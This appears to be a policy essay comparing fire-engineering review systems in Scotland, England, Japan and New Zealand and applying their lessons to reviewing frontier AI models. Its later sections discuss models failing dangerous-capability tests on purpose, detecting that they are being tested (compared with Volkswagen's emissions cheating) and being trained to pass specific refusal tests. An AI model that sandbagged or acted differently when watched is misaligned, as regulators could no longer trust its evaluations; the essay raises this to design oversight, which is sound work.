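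The Scottish Building Standards Hub opened in 2024, after a two-year pilot, to support all 32 local authorities, according to the Scottish Government's *Verification delivery model workstream*. It also runs training and settles disputes, and it had eight staff in February 2025. Minutes of that month's meeting, in the Hub's *Fire Engineering Expert Hub Working Group* (2025), record that a standing panel of fire experts would have been out of proportion to the few complex applications Scotland receives, which seems to be why it did not set one up.

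The hub's own staff help verifiers with designs of medium complexity. If a design is beyond them, they find an outside expert and pay reasonable costs. The local verifier still makes the decision.

According to the minutes, one advantage is that the expert takes on no extra professional liability. That should make experts easier to recruit, but it also means an expert who gives careless advice has less to lose.

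### England's Building Safety Regulator

England went further and gave a national body the power to decide. Since 2023, nobody may start building a tall block of flats until the Building Safety Regulator approves the plans at a stage called gateway 2. At first, the regulator formed a separate team for each application, usually with a building inspector, a structural engineer and a fire specialist, most of whom worked for other organisations.

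The law gives the Building Safety Regulator 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new building. By August 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks, and the regulator was approving only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). The regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) lists what was holding up 91 older applications for new buildings. Building inspectors were an obstacle in 27 cases, structural engineers in ten and fire engineers in eight. Five were held up by computational fluid dynamics, the kind of smoke simulation that Arup used at Stansted, because the regulator was struggling to find people who could assess it.

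A national body can therefore run short of the same expertise as a council, and then every project in the country waits. It can also make the shortage worse by hiring. The Building Safety Regulator wanted a second specialist team to handle repairs to existing blocks, but the country had too few qualified people, and the regulator had just hired many of them for its first team.

That first team, the Innovation Unit, had taken over new applications in August 2025 with its own inspectors and engineers. In December a House of Lords committee called the delays unacceptable. Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025) reports that the committee wanted clearer guidance for review teams on what counts as evidence of compliance, the same team to review similar buildings, and long-term funding to train inspectors. In January 2026 the regulator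 became a separate public body, and its staff finished moving out of the Health and Safety Executive in June (UK government).

Approvals are now much faster. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the regulator approved 40 of 42 applications for new buildings and conversions, with a median time of 20 weeks (Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026)). That is still over the legal limit. Applications for repairs to existing blocks took 32 weeks.

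Between April and June, the regulator decided 37 applications for new buildings and approved 33 of them, or 89%. Another 17 applications were invalid or withdrawn, and counting these as failures lowers the approval rate to 61%.

Nobody can yet tell whether faster approval has affected safety. Designers may have learned what the regulator wants, or the regulator may have become easier to satisfy. The regulator must inspect the evidence again before people move in, but no new block approved under this system has reached that stage.

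The Building Safety Regulator also still relies on outsiders for most of its expertise. In June, it counted 152 of its own people working on applications, all of them case officers, "regulatory leads" or their managers (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The 493 outsiders included 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals, only eight of whom belonged to its permanent specialist teams. Applications for complex new buildings took a median of 32 weeks, ten weeks longer than those for new buildings overall.

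### Japan's three routes

Japan tries to save its best experts for the designs that need them. Meacham's study for the Scottish Government describes three ways to show that a building meets the fire requirements of Japan's Building Standard Law.

| Route | What the designer does | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Follows prescriptive rules | A local official or a private inspection body |
| B | Uses a standard calculation set out by the government | A local official or a private inspection body |
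| C | Uses an advanced calculation of their own | A designated evaluation body, then the minister |

There were 27 designated evaluation bodies when Meacham wrote in 2018, and they brought in the country's most senior fire researchers and academics to review Route C designs.

Meacham says these reviewers tend to be conservative and usually compare a Route C design with the simpler equations of Route B. He had heard that designers found it very hard to get approval for anything based on computational fluid dynamics, because they could not easily prove that the software was valid. The Stansted terminal might therefore have had trouble getting approval in Japan.

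The professors have good reason to be cautious, because the ten simulations of the Glasgow test fire differed widely. But if they measure every advanced design against the standard method, designers gain little from using a better method, and the professors, who are best able to recognise a real improvement, may end up blocking it.

### New Zealand's standard fire

In 2012, New Zealand introduced C/VM2, which is similar to Route B. It is a verification method, meaning an official calculation procedure with set inputs and pass marks. The designer works through ten scenarios, including a blocked exit, a fire that starts in an empty room and a fire in which a safety system fails. The building passes if people can escape before smoke and toxic gas reach the building code's limits.

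For most buildings, C/VM2 sets the growth of the main design fire at Q = 0.0469t², the "fast" rate. It sets a slower rate for car parks and a faster one for goods in high stacks. Because an engineer can't choose a medium rate for an exhibition hall, the council only has to check that the report uses the right number, rather than judge whether the engineer's choice was reasonable.

The method also protects designers from cautious councils. Kurban and Chow note that a council can't refuse consent to a design that follows one of the government's official methods.

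The same inputs can still produce different answers, as Johansson and colleagues found with their theatre fire, so somebody has to check how the engineer modelled the building.

The standard fire can also be wrong for an unusual building. It is probably too severe for a swimming pool, whose owner may have to pay for protection it doesn't need. It could be too mild for a building with exposed timber walls that add their own fuel, or for a room full of lithium batteries. A standard fire that is too mild is more dangerous than one that is too severe, because the report will look normal and the council may have no grounds to refuse it. A fixed method therefore needs clear limits on where designers may use it, and officials who can tell when a building falls outside them.

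Meacham wanted a method like this for Scotland too, but only for simple departures from the guidance (Scottish Government).

### One institute for several AI regulators

Pooling reviewers makes more sense for AI than for buildings, because there are few frontier models and people in many countries use the same ones. Every building is different, and England's regulator made 403 gateway 2 decisions in 12 weeks.

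Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and a proper review takes 40 person-months, ten times what the outside reviewers spent on DeepMind's safety case. One institute could review all 24 models with 80 full-time staff. If ten countries each reviewed every model separately, they would need 800 staff and would compete for the same candidates.

Countries can share this sort of work, as they do through the European Medicines Agency. National agencies lend it assessors. Traditionally, two national teams assess a new drug separately before a committee gives one opinion for the whole EU. The European Commission then decides whether to authorise the drug.

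Using two teams reduces the risk that one mistake spreads to every country. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft.

Drug companies send their data to a European agency because they can't sell in Europe otherwise. An AI institute serving several countries would need the same leverage, and its members would have to trust one another with unreleased models that governments increasingly treat as strategic assets. Ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The network has run joint tests, but it doesn't approve models.

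Sharing would be easier within one country. Bank, hospital and energy regulators may all receive safety cases that depend on the same model. An institute could examine the model's abilities and safeguards once for all three. The hospital regulator would still have to judge whether nurses would notice the model's mistakes, and it is better placed than the institute to do so.

Like the Scottish hub, the institute could advise these regulators without taking over their decisions. But a regulator that can't follow the advice will probably adopt it anyway, and the institute would then be making decisions that the regulator is responsible for. To avoid this, the institute could list the assumptions its conclusion depends on and say what would change that conclusion. Regulators should tell the institute what they decided and what happened afterwards, since New Zealand's reviewers often had no way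 to learn whether their advice was good.

### Hiring and keeping reviewers

Low pay is one reason Scottish councils struggle to hire fire engineers (Scottish Government), and the gap between public and private pay is much wider in AI. A shared institute can at least let several regulators split the cost of a few high salaries, or it can charge developers for reviews. New Zealand's unit charged for its time, and the European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees.

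Japan's solution is to borrow academics who already have jobs. An AI institute could do the same for difficult cases, although many leading AI academics consult for developers or receive research money from them. Specialists on loan from companies would have more recent knowledge but a more obvious conflict of interest. Borrowed staff also take what they have learned with them when they leave, so the institute would need some permanent staff who remember earlier cases.

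The institute could let its reviewers see every company's unreleased models and private safety arguments, which no developer can offer. A reviewer who has read 20 safety cases will recognise a weak one faster than somebody who has only worked on their own employer's. The institute would keep good reviewers longer if they could also do research and publish it. The best would probably leave if they spent all their time clearing a backlog.

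Deadlines create their own problems. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for targets for how quickly it made decisions. Approvals sped up, but in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, though the agency disputed their data. AI developers would press for short deadlines too. If an institute could pause a deadline while it waited for missing information, as two of New Zealand's audits recommended, it would at least not have to either guess or give up its chance to comment.

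### Fixed tests for routine models

An AI regulator could copy Japan's division of labour. Simple rules can cover some duties, such as reporting incidents. The regulator could use a standard set of tests to decide routine cases, and experts would review a full safety case for the rest. A routine case might be a small update to a model the experts have already reviewed, or a new model much less capable than others that the public has used safely for a year.

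The standard would have to set the test conditions as well as the questions, just as C/VM2 sets the conditions for fires. These would include how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, how much computing power the tester uses and what score would require review by the experts. China's content standard already has a fixed pass mark of this kind.

However, the most important AI tests are for dangerous abilities, and a model passes them by doing badly, whereas a building passes a fire test by performing well. Approval would therefore be easier to get if a developer made little effort to bring out its model's abilities, or if the model failed on purpose. The institute should run these tests itself, and should treat a score far below what a model's size and other results suggest as a reason to send the model to the experts.

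The institute could also send some passing models for full review. It would do better to concentrate on models that only just passed and those with unusual features, such as a new way of remembering earlier work, than to choose at random. Wade needed only 24 reports to find a serious problem in New Zealand because around 40% of them were poor. If only 1% of models that passed the standard tests were dangerous, a random sample of 25 would have a 22% chance of including any.

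Fixed tests could save experts a lot of time on models that are clearly weak. They would save less time on a frontier developer's most capable new model, which is almost by definition not routine.

### When the tests go out of date

A standard fire can remain reasonable for years because furniture changes slowly, but AI tests can become useless within months. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, most of its tests of automated research had already become too easy for its models.

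A pass mark can go out of date even when the test still works. For example, a limit that assumes a model can work alone for an hour makes little sense once developers give it tools to work alone for a week.

A legislature can't rewrite tests every few months, so the institute would need the power to do so. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk. Each test could also carry an expiry date, after which models would need full review until the institute replaced it. Expiry dates would be inconvenient, but they would give developers a reason to help write new tests and would prevent old ones from staying in use just because replacing them was a lot of work.

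### Training towards the tests

Developers who know what a test contains can prepare their models for it. They may also do so unintentionally, because published questions end up on the websites from which they collect training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets.

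Fire engineers also design to pass the test. An engineer who knows the standard fire will add just enough smoke extraction to pass, but that extraction will also work in other fires, up to a point. However, training a model to refuse the particular dangerous requests in a test may do little to stop it from complying when the same requests are worded differently.

The institute could keep its questions secret and replace them often. It would have to run them on its own computers or under strict controls, because a developer that hosts the model can usually record every question sent to it. Secrecy would limit outside criticism, which was possible for DeepMind's awareness tests only because the company had described them publicly. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and some retired questions, and let a few outside experts inspect the current ones.

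New test questions won't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference in 2014 by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU later made road tests compulsory. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's test results with records of what it does for real users. Developers hold those records, so the regulator would need the legal power to demand them.
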